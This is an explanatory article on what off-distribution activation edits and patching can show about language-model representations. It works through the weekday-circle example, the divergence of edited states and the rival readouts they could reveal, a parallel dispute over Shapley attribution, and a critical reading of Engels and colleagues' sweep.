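# What off-distribution activation edits can and cannot prove about internal representations

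## What is an off-distribution activation edit?

An off-distribution activation edit is an experiment on a neural network, usually a language model. While the model is processing a text, a researcher replaces some of its internal numbers with values that no text would produce, then lets the computation continue and records the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers mainly use it to find out which aspect of an internal state the rest of the model responds to, such as a vector's direction or length. They disagree about how much these artificial states can reveal about the states that occur when the model processes text normally.

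### Activations, logits and patching

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector and adds to it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Through a mechanism called attention, a position can also take in information from earlier positions, but not from later ones.

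After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The margin is the difference between the logit of the highest-scoring token and that of another token. This measure is convenient for experiments because an edit can shrink the margin a good deal before the answer changes.

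The basic experiment, activation patching, takes three runs. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the target run, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names.

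The source prompt determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model represents the language of the text, while patching from a prompt ending in "the country of" would locate what determines whether the model names a city or a country. The patch cannot locate information that the two prompts share.

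A whole activation holds many kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only a part of it. The simplest part is a single direction. Let u_A be the activation in the target run, u_B the activation in the source run, and v a vector of length one that points in the chosen direction. The amount of v in an activation is the dot product of the two: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Call these amounts c_A and c_B. The patch takes out the target's amount of v and puts in the source's:

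u_patched = u_A + (c_B − c_A)v

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), u_A = (2, 1, 5) and u_B = (3, 4, 1). Then c_A = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and c_B = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The patch adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the result is (3.8, 3.4, 5). This vector has the source's amount of v and matches the target in every direction at right angles to v, but it occurred in neither run. c_B doesn't have to come from a source run. In a deliberate off-distribution edit, the researcher replaces it with a chosen number, such as 50 or −5.

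### Directions, planes and curves

The formula suits a feature that one number can describe. In this literature, a feature is a property of the text that activations represent. For example, if a model represents the size of a number along some direction, moving the activation along that direction should make the represented number larger or smaller. Some features need more than one number, and the standard example is the day of the week.

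*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An idealised version of the circle gives day number α the coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). If Monday is day 0, it sits at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The first coordinate alone does not identify the day, since it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, but on the circle they are neighbours, as they are in the calendar.

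The two coordinates span a plane, which is one kind of subspace. A subspace is a line, a plane or any higher-dimensional flat slice of activation space, and researchers can patch it without changing the rest of the activation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the patched activation as h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o), where h_o is the original activation, h_c is the activation from the other prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. When R has a single column, this reduces to the formula for one direction.

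The circle is a curve in the plane, and most points of the plane are not on it. An activation manifold is a curve or surface that the natural activations for a concept lie on or near. In practice, researchers partly construct it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over a set of template sentences for each weekday, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, where even spacing would give about 51. The curve between the seven averages comes from the fitting and may not correspond to anything in the model.

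After an edit to the weekday plane, other parts of the same activation may still carry the original day, and later layers could read it from there. Engels and colleagues therefore set the coordinates in the plane to those of a new day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts in the task. The second operation is called mean ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it deletes only the information that varies across the prompts, so what they share, such as generic grammar processing, can survive. The older alternative, zero ablation, replaces the values with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda find it a little less principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

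The mean of several activations can also be off-distribution. For example, if a model represents the seven weekdays as evenly spaced points on a circle, their mean is the centre, where there is no weekday.

### Three ways for a state to be unnatural

A model's activations at one layer, collected over a large amount of ordinary text, form a cloud of points. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an edited activation as divergent when it falls outside the region that natural activations of the intended class occupy. For example, an edit meant to produce "Wednesday" is compared with natural activations for "Wednesday". An activation can fail to be natural in three ways, some easier to notice than others.

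The clearest case is a vector far outside the cloud. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Multiplying by 15 would move Monday from (1, 0) to (15, 0), while no day on the ring is more than 1 from the center. Engels and colleagues made smaller edits of this kind when they tried a grid of positions off the weekday circle.

Simple measurements can detect extreme cases. In experiments on Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited activations with unedited ones by angle and length. The cosine of the angle stayed above 0.99, and the ratio of lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, pairs of natural activations had cosines from 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The length ratios for edited activations are within the natural range, but the result for angles is less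 clear than the paper suggests, since a cosine of 0.99 would be below that range. Both measures also depend on the whole vector, so an edit confined to one small plane may barely change them.

An off-distribution state is harder to spot when each part is natural and only the combination is not. For example, combining Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's second gives (1, 0.97). Both numbers occur on the ring, but the point is about 1.4 radii from the centre, where there are no days. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates one at a time can produce such states unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. If they fill a disc of radius r, some pairs of source and target produce a point r√2 from the centre. Checking each coordinate's range would not catch any of these points. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately created such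 states in real language models. They spread a disturbance over 128 neurons and clipped each one to its natural range, so that only the joint pattern was abnormal.

Finally, a natural vector can be inserted into a context that would not have produced it. In the Eiffel Tower patch, for example, the inserted activation comes unaltered from a real run, so inspecting that vector alone would reveal nothing wrong. But the earlier positions still hold the tokens of "Colosseum", and later layers can access them through attention. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect "spoofing". In mild cases, the model treats one input as though it were another. In more serious cases, the inserted information contradicts information elsewhere in the network, and later activations may become incoherent because training never shaped the model's response to the contradiction.

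The surrounding context matters much more in some cases than in others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in both directions between pairs of prompts, and ranked the heads by their effect in each direction. If a head's effect did not depend on its surroundings, the two rankings would agree. The correlation between them was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in a single word. It fell to 0.15 on a task with prompts that differ more, in which GPT-2 medium must work out which of two people receives an object. Part of the reason is that the residual stream carries information from earlier layers around the patched component, and later layers combine that information with the patch.

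By this last standard, nearly every patch is off-distribution, including the routine ones the field relies on, so calling an edit off-distribution is not in itself an objection. How far off-distribution it is matters more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that activations copied from another prompt tend to disturb the model less than ablations do. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt lead to abnormal behaviour inside the model, and warns that conclusions from them may be unreliable.

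### What an edit could be evidence for

When an edit changes the output, researchers make claims of very different strength about what the result shows. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. Much of this ambiguity comes from terms such as "encodes" and "the circuit". For off-distribution edits, it helps to distinguish three claims.

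The weakest claim is that a component matters to the output. Patching supports this fairly directly, at least for the prompts in the experiment, but a component can matter by being necessary for a behaviour or by being sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that works only when a partner component also holds the right information. Copying its activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't fails to fix the output, because the partner still holds the wrong information. Copying in the other direction removes the right answer, so the component is necessary but not sufficient. If two components can each do the job alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

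A stronger claim is that later layers use a particular property of the activation. The readout is the function by which these layers turn an activation into an effect on the output. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", and moving the activation within the weekday plane from Monday's point to Wednesday's changes the answer from Wednesday to Friday. This edit shows that the plane matters, but not whether the readout uses only the point's angle or also its distance from the centre, because every day has the same radius on the idealised circle. Moving the activation to a point with Wednesday's angle and half the usual radius can test this. The margin should stay the same if the readout uses only the angle, and change if it also uses the distance. Researchers most often leave the natural distribution on purpose to test claims of this kind.

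The strongest claim is that the model computes its answer in a given way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) separates claims about components from explanations that take the form of a separate high-level model of the computation. Evidence for a claim about components can fall well short of supporting such an explanation, as calendar arithmetic shows. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, which later layers turn into February. It does this even though it represents months and weekdays on circles, which would suggest that it moves halfway round. When they patched the intermediate result from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and the patch never made it answer with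 a month. At the position where the model forms its answer, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18.

This does not contradict Engels and colleagues' finding of a circle at the position of the day or month, where editing the circle does change the answer. But it means that someone could be right about the shape of a representation and that the shape has effects, and still be wrong about the algorithm.

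Edits that create unnatural states can produce the expected answer through pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, which is a further risk for claims about the algorithm. Liu and Chen therefore count an edit as misleading about the natural mechanism if its result depends on later computation that is absent from ordinary runs with the same output. Such an edit may still show that the component can affect the answer. Grant and colleagues say more generally that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

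## Why could a state the model never enters show what it reads?

When the activations for all weekdays lie on a circle, and so have the same radius, natural text cannot show whether later layers use the radius. This is the argument for editing activations off the circle. How much such an edit can add depends on which readouts the researcher compares and which output they record.

### Reading a day from the circle

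On the idealised weekday circle, which has radius 1, let φ_k = 2πk/7 be the angle of day k and c_k its point. An edit can place the activation x anywhere in the plane, at distance r from the centre and angle θ. The readout then gives each day a logit. Four simple candidates are:

- **Angle:** logit_k = cos(θ − φ_k)
- **Linear:** logit_k = r·cos(θ − φ_k), which is the dot product of x and c_k
- **Nearest point:** logit_k = −‖x − c_k‖², which is highest for the day whose point is closest to x
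- **One coordinate:** logit_k = −(x₁ − cos φ_k)², which depends only on the first coordinate of x

Natural data are enough to reject the one-coordinate readout, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate and their logits would always tie.

The other three readouts agree on every natural input. On the circle r is 1, so the angle and linear logits are identical. For the nearest-point readout, expanding the square gives

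−‖x − c_k‖² = 2r·cos(θ − φ_k) − r² − 1

The last two terms are the same for every day. Adding the same number to all seven logits doesn't change the days' relative probabilities, so at every radius this readout gives the same relative probabilities as the linear one with its logits doubled. A researcher doesn't know the readout's overall scale in advance, so the factor of two doesn't help distinguish the two readouts.

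Leaving the circle does not change the winning day either. At any r above 0, all three readouts rank the days by cos(θ − φ_k), so the day with the closest angle wins. A map of the winners would show the same seven wedges in each case. (At the centre the angle is undefined, and the linear and nearest-point readouts give a seven-way tie.)

The margin is more informative. Suppose the activation is at Tuesday's angle. Tuesday's cosine is 1 and each neighbouring day's is 0.623, so the angle readout has a margin of 0.377 at every radius r. The linear readout's margin is 0.377r, which grows with the radius.

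| Readout | Margin at r = 0.5 | Margin at r = 1 | Margin at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Linear | 0.188 | 0.377 | 0.753 |
| Nearest point | 0.377 | 0.753 | 1.506 |

Because the scale is unknown, the ratio of margins at different radii is the useful measurement. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 doubles the margin under the linear and nearest-point readouts and leaves it unchanged under the angle readout. Tuesday's probability among the seven days rises from 22 to 31 to 46 per cent across the three radii under the linear readout, and stays at 31 per cent under the angle readout.

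A real readout may also favour some days whatever the activation is. Suppose the linear readout adds a bias of 0.2 to Monday's logit. On the circle, every day still wins at its own point, although at Tuesday's point Tuesday now leads Monday by only 0.177. At Tuesday's angle and r = 0.5, Tuesday has a logit of 0.5 and Monday has 0.5 × 0.623 + 0.2 = 0.512, so Monday wins. Monday also wins at the centre. Without the bias, the boundary between Monday and Tuesday is a straight line through the centre. The bias shifts that line 0.23 towards Tuesday, which changes the winner over a wide range of angles near the centre but only a narrow range far out. The same bias in an angle readout would widen Monday's wedge equally at all radii. So when the biases are unequal, a map of which day wins at each point can distinguish the two readouts, mainly near the centre.

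### What natural data leave open

The linear logit minus the angle logit is (r − 1)·cos(θ − φ_k), which is zero whenever r = 1. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the general pattern in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If some quantity, such as r − 1, is zero on all the data, then adding a multiple of it to a function doesn't change the function's output on the data. Many functions therefore agree on every natural input but disagree elsewhere.

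Joshi and colleagues call such a family an equivalence class, and stress that its size depends on what the researcher can do to the system. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A researcher can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can with a magnet.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a related result for language models. Let F(x) be the function that later layers compute from an activation x. Suppose we add to F a term ζᵀ(x − x₁), where x₁ is one natural activation and ζ is a vector orthogonal to every difference between natural activations. This term is zero on every natural activation, so no statistic of natural activations and outputs can detect it. But if an edit moves activations, on average, in a direction that is not a linear combination of those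 differences, we can choose ζ to raise or lower the edit's effect by any amount, so natural data cannot determine the effect's size or sign.

Only the curved version of the argument works for the weekday circle, because the seven days already span the plane and changing the radius stays within that plane. The seven natural points would completely determine a linear readout, so the ambiguity comes from not knowing the readout's form.

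Statistics from natural data can mislead people about which features a model uses. Guo and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, a linear fit to natural data correctly predicted the direction of a removal's effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases with a nonzero effect. The gradient predicted it correctly in 91 to 97 per cent.

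The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation starts to move, and a researcher with access to the weights can compute it in one backward pass. In the weekday example, the margin changes at a rate of 0.377 per unit of radius under the linear readout and 0 under the angle readout. A small edit, from r = 1 to r = 1.05, would therefore be enough to tell the two readouts apart, if the margin is measured precisely. But the gradient describes only how the output changes near the starting activation, and the readout may behave differently further away.

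Real circles are also less regular than the idealised one. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction that appears as varying distance from the centre, and they suggest that the overall structure is closer to a cone. Natural text may therefore contain some evidence about radius. That evidence is hard to interpret because radius could vary with something else that also affects the margin, such as how clearly the text refers to a day. An edit lets the researcher set the radius independently of such factors.

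### The shape may come from the data

We can't infer the readout from the circle alone, though that would be simpler. The days could lie on a circle even if the model did not compute with angles, because the circle has a good explanation that does not involve any computation with it.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) starts from how often pairs of months appear near each other in text. This depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. In a table of these statistics, each row is therefore roughly a shifted copy of the row above, and the table's main patterns of variation are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from such co-occurrences, recover those patterns. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude and puts the months on a circle, while faster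 waves add smaller ripples. The circle remains even when the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports the same pattern in Wikipedia text, where January occurs more often with December and February than with August. It also reports that an autoencoder trained on that text learns a matching circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

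A word-embedding model does no calendar arithmetic, so its circle can't be evidence of any. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Later layers may still use the circle, and Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models use such shapes to count forwards and backwards. But the geometry only describes where natural activations lie, so claims about what later layers do with them need separate evidence.

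If the statistical explanation is right and the days share a radius because text treats them alike, then training has not directly shaped how later layers respond at other radii. Their response there depends on the kind of function that training happened to produce. The edit is meant to reveal that function, but the response may also be an accident that has never affected an ordinary answer.

### Four conditions for the inference

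Suppose a researcher halves the radius and the margin halves too. This result supports a linear readout over an angle readout only if several conditions hold.

The edit must change only the property in question. Changing the radius can also change other properties, because transformers normally rescale activations before a layer reads them. Suppose the part of an activation in the weekday plane has length 3 and the rest has length 4, so the whole has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the parts have lengths 0.60 and 0.80. If the researcher doubles the weekday part to 6, the whole has length 7.2, and the rescaled parts have lengths 0.83 and 0.55. The weekday part has grown by only 39 per cent, and the untouched rest has shrunk by nearly a third. Either could cause a change in the margin. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating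 the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, point out that even if stimulation keeps one group of neurons within its usual patterns, it breaks that group's usual relation to the neurons outside it.

An edit can show what the model reads on natural inputs only if the machinery that responds to the edit also handles those inputs. The edit may instead act through a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. For example, a model could have an angle readout plus a component that adds (r − 1)·cos(θ − φ_k) to each logit only when r is above 1. At r = 2 the model's margin would be 0.753, exactly as with a linear readout, although the model uses only the angle on every natural input. Testing at r = 0.5 would expose this component, since the margin would still be 0.377 instead of shrinking with r, but that test could miss a component that also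 acts when r is below 1.

Jazayeri and Afraz recommend avoiding such effects by staying within the brain's natural patterns of activity. They compare the experimenter to a Martian studying a clock, who would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel than by moving its atoms one by one. The advice works well for testing angle, because a researcher can move an activation from Monday's point to Wednesday's without leaving the circle, but it can't help test radius on an ideal circle, because every natural point has the same radius.

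To tell rival readouts apart, an edit must reach a point where they predict different outputs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) designed a vision experiment around this requirement in *Controversial stimuli*, which compared nine computer models of how people recognise handwritten digits. The models mostly agreed on ordinary images, so the researchers generated images that one model would label a 7 and another a 3. People's judgements of such an image can't match both models. The researchers showed 720 of these images to 30 people, along with 100 ordinary digits. The best predictor of their judgements was a model that learns what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. For many pairs of the more conventional classifiers, though, people's judgements matched neither model.

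An edit can eliminate candidate readouts, but the one that survives is only the best of those the researcher considered. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives reason to take this limit seriously, because it reports that several incompatible algorithms passed a standard causal test of interpretability with a perfect score in a setting that allowed an exhaustive search.

On the weekday circle, comparing only the days can't distinguish the linear readout from the nearest-point readout, wherever the researcher moves the activation. Adding an unrelated word to the comparison can distinguish them. At Tuesday's angle, moving from r = 1 to r = 2 raises Tuesday's linear logit from 1 to 2 but lowers its nearest-point logit from 0 to −1. If the logit for "banana" stays the same, Tuesday's logit rises relative to it under the linear readout and falls relative to it under the nearest-point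 readout.

Finally, the researcher must record an output that differs between the readouts being compared. When the biases are equal, recording only the day with the highest logit cannot distinguish the angle readout from the linear one, however many points the researcher tests. This matters for the sweep by Engels and colleagues, who recorded that day at each position.

### True to the model or true to the data?

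Researchers in feature attribution had much the same argument several years earlier. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and age. A popular method uses Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over all possible orders.

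The method needs an expected prediction when only some inputs are known, and there are two main ways to fill in the rest. The conditional approach draws the missing inputs from cases that match the known ones. The interventional approach draws them from the whole population regardless of the known ones, so it may combine an adult's height with a toddler's age.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the interventional approach with a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output is simply the first input. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value is equally common. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and this difference has to be divided between the inputs. The conditional approach gives each input 1/4, because learning either one reveals the other, even though the model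 never uses the second. The interventional approach gives the first input 1/2 and the second nothing. To do so, it has to evaluate the model on the pair (0, 1), which never occurs in the data.

Frye and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is uncontrolled because nobody trained it on them. To demonstrate this, they generated data in which an outlier differed from normal points in five of its 20 features, and trained a detector that was right every time. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the most credit. The interventional explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The method had created artificial outliers by splicing together features from different points.

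In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it to reduce its dependence on the input for sex. The two versions gave the same prediction on 98.5 per cent of the data. The interventional method attributed none of the second version's predictions to sex. That is reasonable if the question is whether the network uses that input, but Frye and colleagues consider it misleading because a network can reconstruct sex from the other inputs and keep nearly all of the original bias.

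Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional methods depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the lender's model. On data from a lending company, replacing the highest-ranked inputs with average values reduced the predicted risk of default far more under the interventional ranking than under the conditional one. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the biology, and the model is only a tool. In a simulation where the response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. It could give credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

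Researchers still disagree about this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as often the most consequential one in the method and cites prominent researchers on both sides. Two of Janzing's co-authors have since proposed a compromise. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) keep the interventional approach but discard combinations of inputs outside a region around the data, because off-manifold attributions are easy to manipulate. Someone can alter a biased model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanation no longer shows the bias.

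An experiment on the weekday circle that strictly followed this compromise would discard every point off the circle, so it could not distinguish the angle readout from the linear one. Whether that matters depends on the purpose, as it does for loans and genes. Either readout can be used to predict the model's answers to ordinary text, because the two are the same function there. Their predictions differ when someone steers the model by adding a vector to its activations, because this usually changes the radius as well as the angle.

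## What did the sweep over the weekday circle find?

Engels and colleagues first moved activations between the seven points on the weekday circle, which changed the model's answers to calendar questions. They then moved activations to positions all over the plane and concluded that Mistral 7B encodes the day in the angle. The sweep shows that the angle largely decides which day scores highest, but it doesn't test whether the radius has an effect, because they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position.

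### The calendar questions

Each weekday prompt has the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 prompts, and a similar set about months has 144. Engels and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the possible answers. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both models failed when the same kind of arithmetic was written in symbols, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡".

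The weekday errors follow patterns that affect how to interpret the later edits. Of the seven prompts for each duration, Mistral got all seven right for one and two days, six for three and four days, two for five days, three for six days and none for seven days. Of its 18 errors, 13 were exactly one day too early. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 errors, which suggests that its readout favours those two days regardless of the prompt.

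### Moving the day along the circle

Engels and colleagues looked for the plane that contains the circle by fitting a linear probe, which is a linear function that predicts some property of the text from an activation. A Mistral activation has 4,096 entries, so a probe with access to all of them could fit 49 prompts almost perfectly by chance. They therefore reduced each activation to its first five principal components, the five directions in which the activations varied most across the prompts. If x is the activation at the day's position and W is the matrix that extracts the five components, the probe P produces a pair of coordinates, PWx. They chose P to bring these coordinates as close as possible to the day's point on a circle of radius 1.

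The edit runs this process backwards. Let c be the point for the new day and x̄ the average activation over all the prompts. The edited activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

where P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, finds the smallest change in the five components that produces a given change in the two coordinates. (The published formula has x̄ in place of PWx̄, but c has two entries and x̄ has thousands, so the subtraction would not work.) Applying the probe to x* gives exactly c. The original activation x does not appear in the formula at all, so the edited vector is the same whichever day the prompt names.

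Engels and colleagues changed the day in each weekday prompt to each of the other six, for a total of 294 edits, and made 1,584 similar edits to the month prompts. They measured the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the new one. At layer 8 of Mistral the average was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one. If the edit had only erased the original day from the activation, the average should have been zero, because every pair of days occurs in both orders and the differences cancel.

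In the early layers of both models, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded in later layers because, as separate patching experiments show, the models copy the day to the final position of the prompt around layers 15 to 17. After that, an edit at the day's own position comes too late.

The circle edit also usually did better than a patch of all five principal components, even though the circle's plane lies inside the five-dimensional subspace. The circle edit replaced the rest of the activation with an average, while the five-component patch left the rest alone, including any other traces of the original day. Patching the five components and averaging the rest would have shown how much of the circle edit's advantage came from removing those traces.

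Engels and colleagues summed up these results on their conference poster as "the circle is causal". The edits show that the plane can control the answer and that its seven weekday points have the expected effects, but they used no other points on the circle.

### Is it the right plane?

A probe can find a circle that the model doesn't use. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, studied questions such as how many days there are between 15 March and 22 June. In Gemma 2 2B, a sine-and-cosine probe explained 98 per cent of the variation in the dates, but removing the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. They then searched for a subspace that affected the answers, and removing the four-dimensional one they found reduced accuracy from 42 per cent to zero. The two subspaces were about 88 degrees apart, as two random subspaces would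 be. On an untrained model, the probe still explained 96 per cent of the variation.

The weekday plane has passed a test that was not run on this date probe. Engels and colleagues put information into the plane and averaged everything else, which tests whether the plane is enough on its own. Fadnavis and colleagues removed information from an otherwise intact activation, which tests whether the model needs it. A plane can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if Mistral holds the day in several places, the plane could be enough to set the answer even though the model doesn't need it.

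Another concern is that there are only seven days, so their average activations differ in at most six dimensions. A linear probe with access to all six could usually arrange the days around a circle in any order. A probe limited to five components has less freedom, particularly as some of the variation comes from the duration. Still, Engels and colleagues do not report fitting a probe to a shuffled week and repeating the edits, which would be a good control.

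They have better evidence that the calendar order is real. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Mistral's layer 8 activations, using general text, and grouped its dictionary entries by the similarity of their directions. One group defined a plane in which the activations from the weekday prompts formed a circle. They didn't use the weekday labels to choose that plane, and a linear probe with only two inputs can't rearrange the points into a new order. Edits in this plane at layer 8 produced an average logit difference of −2.01, nearly as large as the fitted probe's −2.58.

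The autoencoder's plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 gave 0.03, or no effect. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one. Because the sweep used the coordinates of a fitted probe, this is a reason for some caution about it.

### Leaving the circle

For the sweep, Engels and colleagues used the same formula but replaced c with (r cos θ, r sin θ). The radius r went from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and the angle θ took 100 evenly spaced values. They made the edits at layer 5 of Mistral, well before the model copies the day to the final position. For durations of two, three, four and five days, they mapped the plane, colouring each point by the day with the highest logit.

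These maps show the model's answer to the question, not the day it read from the plane. For a duration of two days, a position the model treats as Monday should have Wednesday's colour. The maps also reflect the model's mistakes. On unedited prompts with a duration of five days, Mistral answers Tuesday for both Thursday and Friday, answers Thursday for both Saturday and Sunday, and never answers Monday or Wednesday, so it makes more sense to compare the five-day map with these unedited answers than with seven equal wedges.

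Engels and colleagues inferred from the maps that Mistral treats the circle as a multi-dimensional representation, with the day encoded in the angle. The maps are good evidence for the multi-dimensional part. If all the logits depended on a single coordinate, the day with the highest logit could change only along that coordinate, and the map would consist of parallel bands. Instead, the colours change with the angle all the way round the centre.

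The claim about the angle is weaker than it may sound. Unless the readout favours some days over others, only the margins can distinguish an angle readout from a linear one. Engels and colleagues report no margins for the sweep in the paper or its appendices.

This gap does little to weaken the paper's main thesis that some features need more than one dimension. A linear readout of two coordinates would fit that thesis as well as an angle readout. Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally" to the title after a debate about what counts as linear, and explain that their features lie in a linear subspace with more than one dimension. They leave open whether models use these features in ways that require them to be non-linear. In an earlier version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Liao and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not found a small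 set of neurons that does the calendar arithmetic with angles.

The maps could contain some indirect evidence about the radius, because Mistral's mistakes suggest that its readout is biased towards some days. The effect of this bias would shrink as the radius grows if the readout were linear, but would be the same at every radius if the readout used only the angle. If Monday or Wednesday appeared on the five-day map only far from the centre, that would be evidence against an angle-only readout. Engels and colleagues don't analyse the maps in this way.

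An edit at the centre of the circle (r = 0) gives roughly the average activation, which has no information about the day. The map still has a colour there because some day always has the highest logit. That colour reflects the model's bias among answers when the activation doesn't indicate which day the question is about.

### The average activation around the plane

Every position in the sweep is off-distribution, including the seven weekday points, because the rest of the activation is an average over all 49 prompts. The positions at radius 1 are therefore not a natural baseline for the rest of the map.

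That average mixes durations as well as days. The duration comes before the day in the prompt, so the activation at the day's position can carry information about both. Engels and colleagues note that the duration accounts for much of the linear structure in their plots of these activations. In a question about two days, the edited position holds a blend of all seven durations while the position of the word "Two" still holds the real one, a combination that no natural prompt would produce.

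At radius 1 the blend seems to do little harm, since the circle edits worked nearly as well as whole-activation patches in the early layers. The other radii have no such check. Near the centre, the average makes up almost all of the activation, and a small margin there could mean that the readout is linear or that the model is responding badly to the blend.

The average also affects the size of the signal that later layers receive, since they rescale the activation before reading it. If the remainder is at right angles to the plane and has length m, the rescaled signal from the plane is proportional to

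r / √(r² + m²)

Suppose the remainder is three times as long as the circle's radius, so m = 3. At r = 1 the signal is 1/√10, or 0.316, and at r = 2 it is 2/√13, or 0.555. Doubling the radius has multiplied the signal by about 1.75 instead of 2. A linear readout of the rescaled activation would give these margins, relative to the margin at r = 1:

| Length of the remainder (m) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
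|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.75 |
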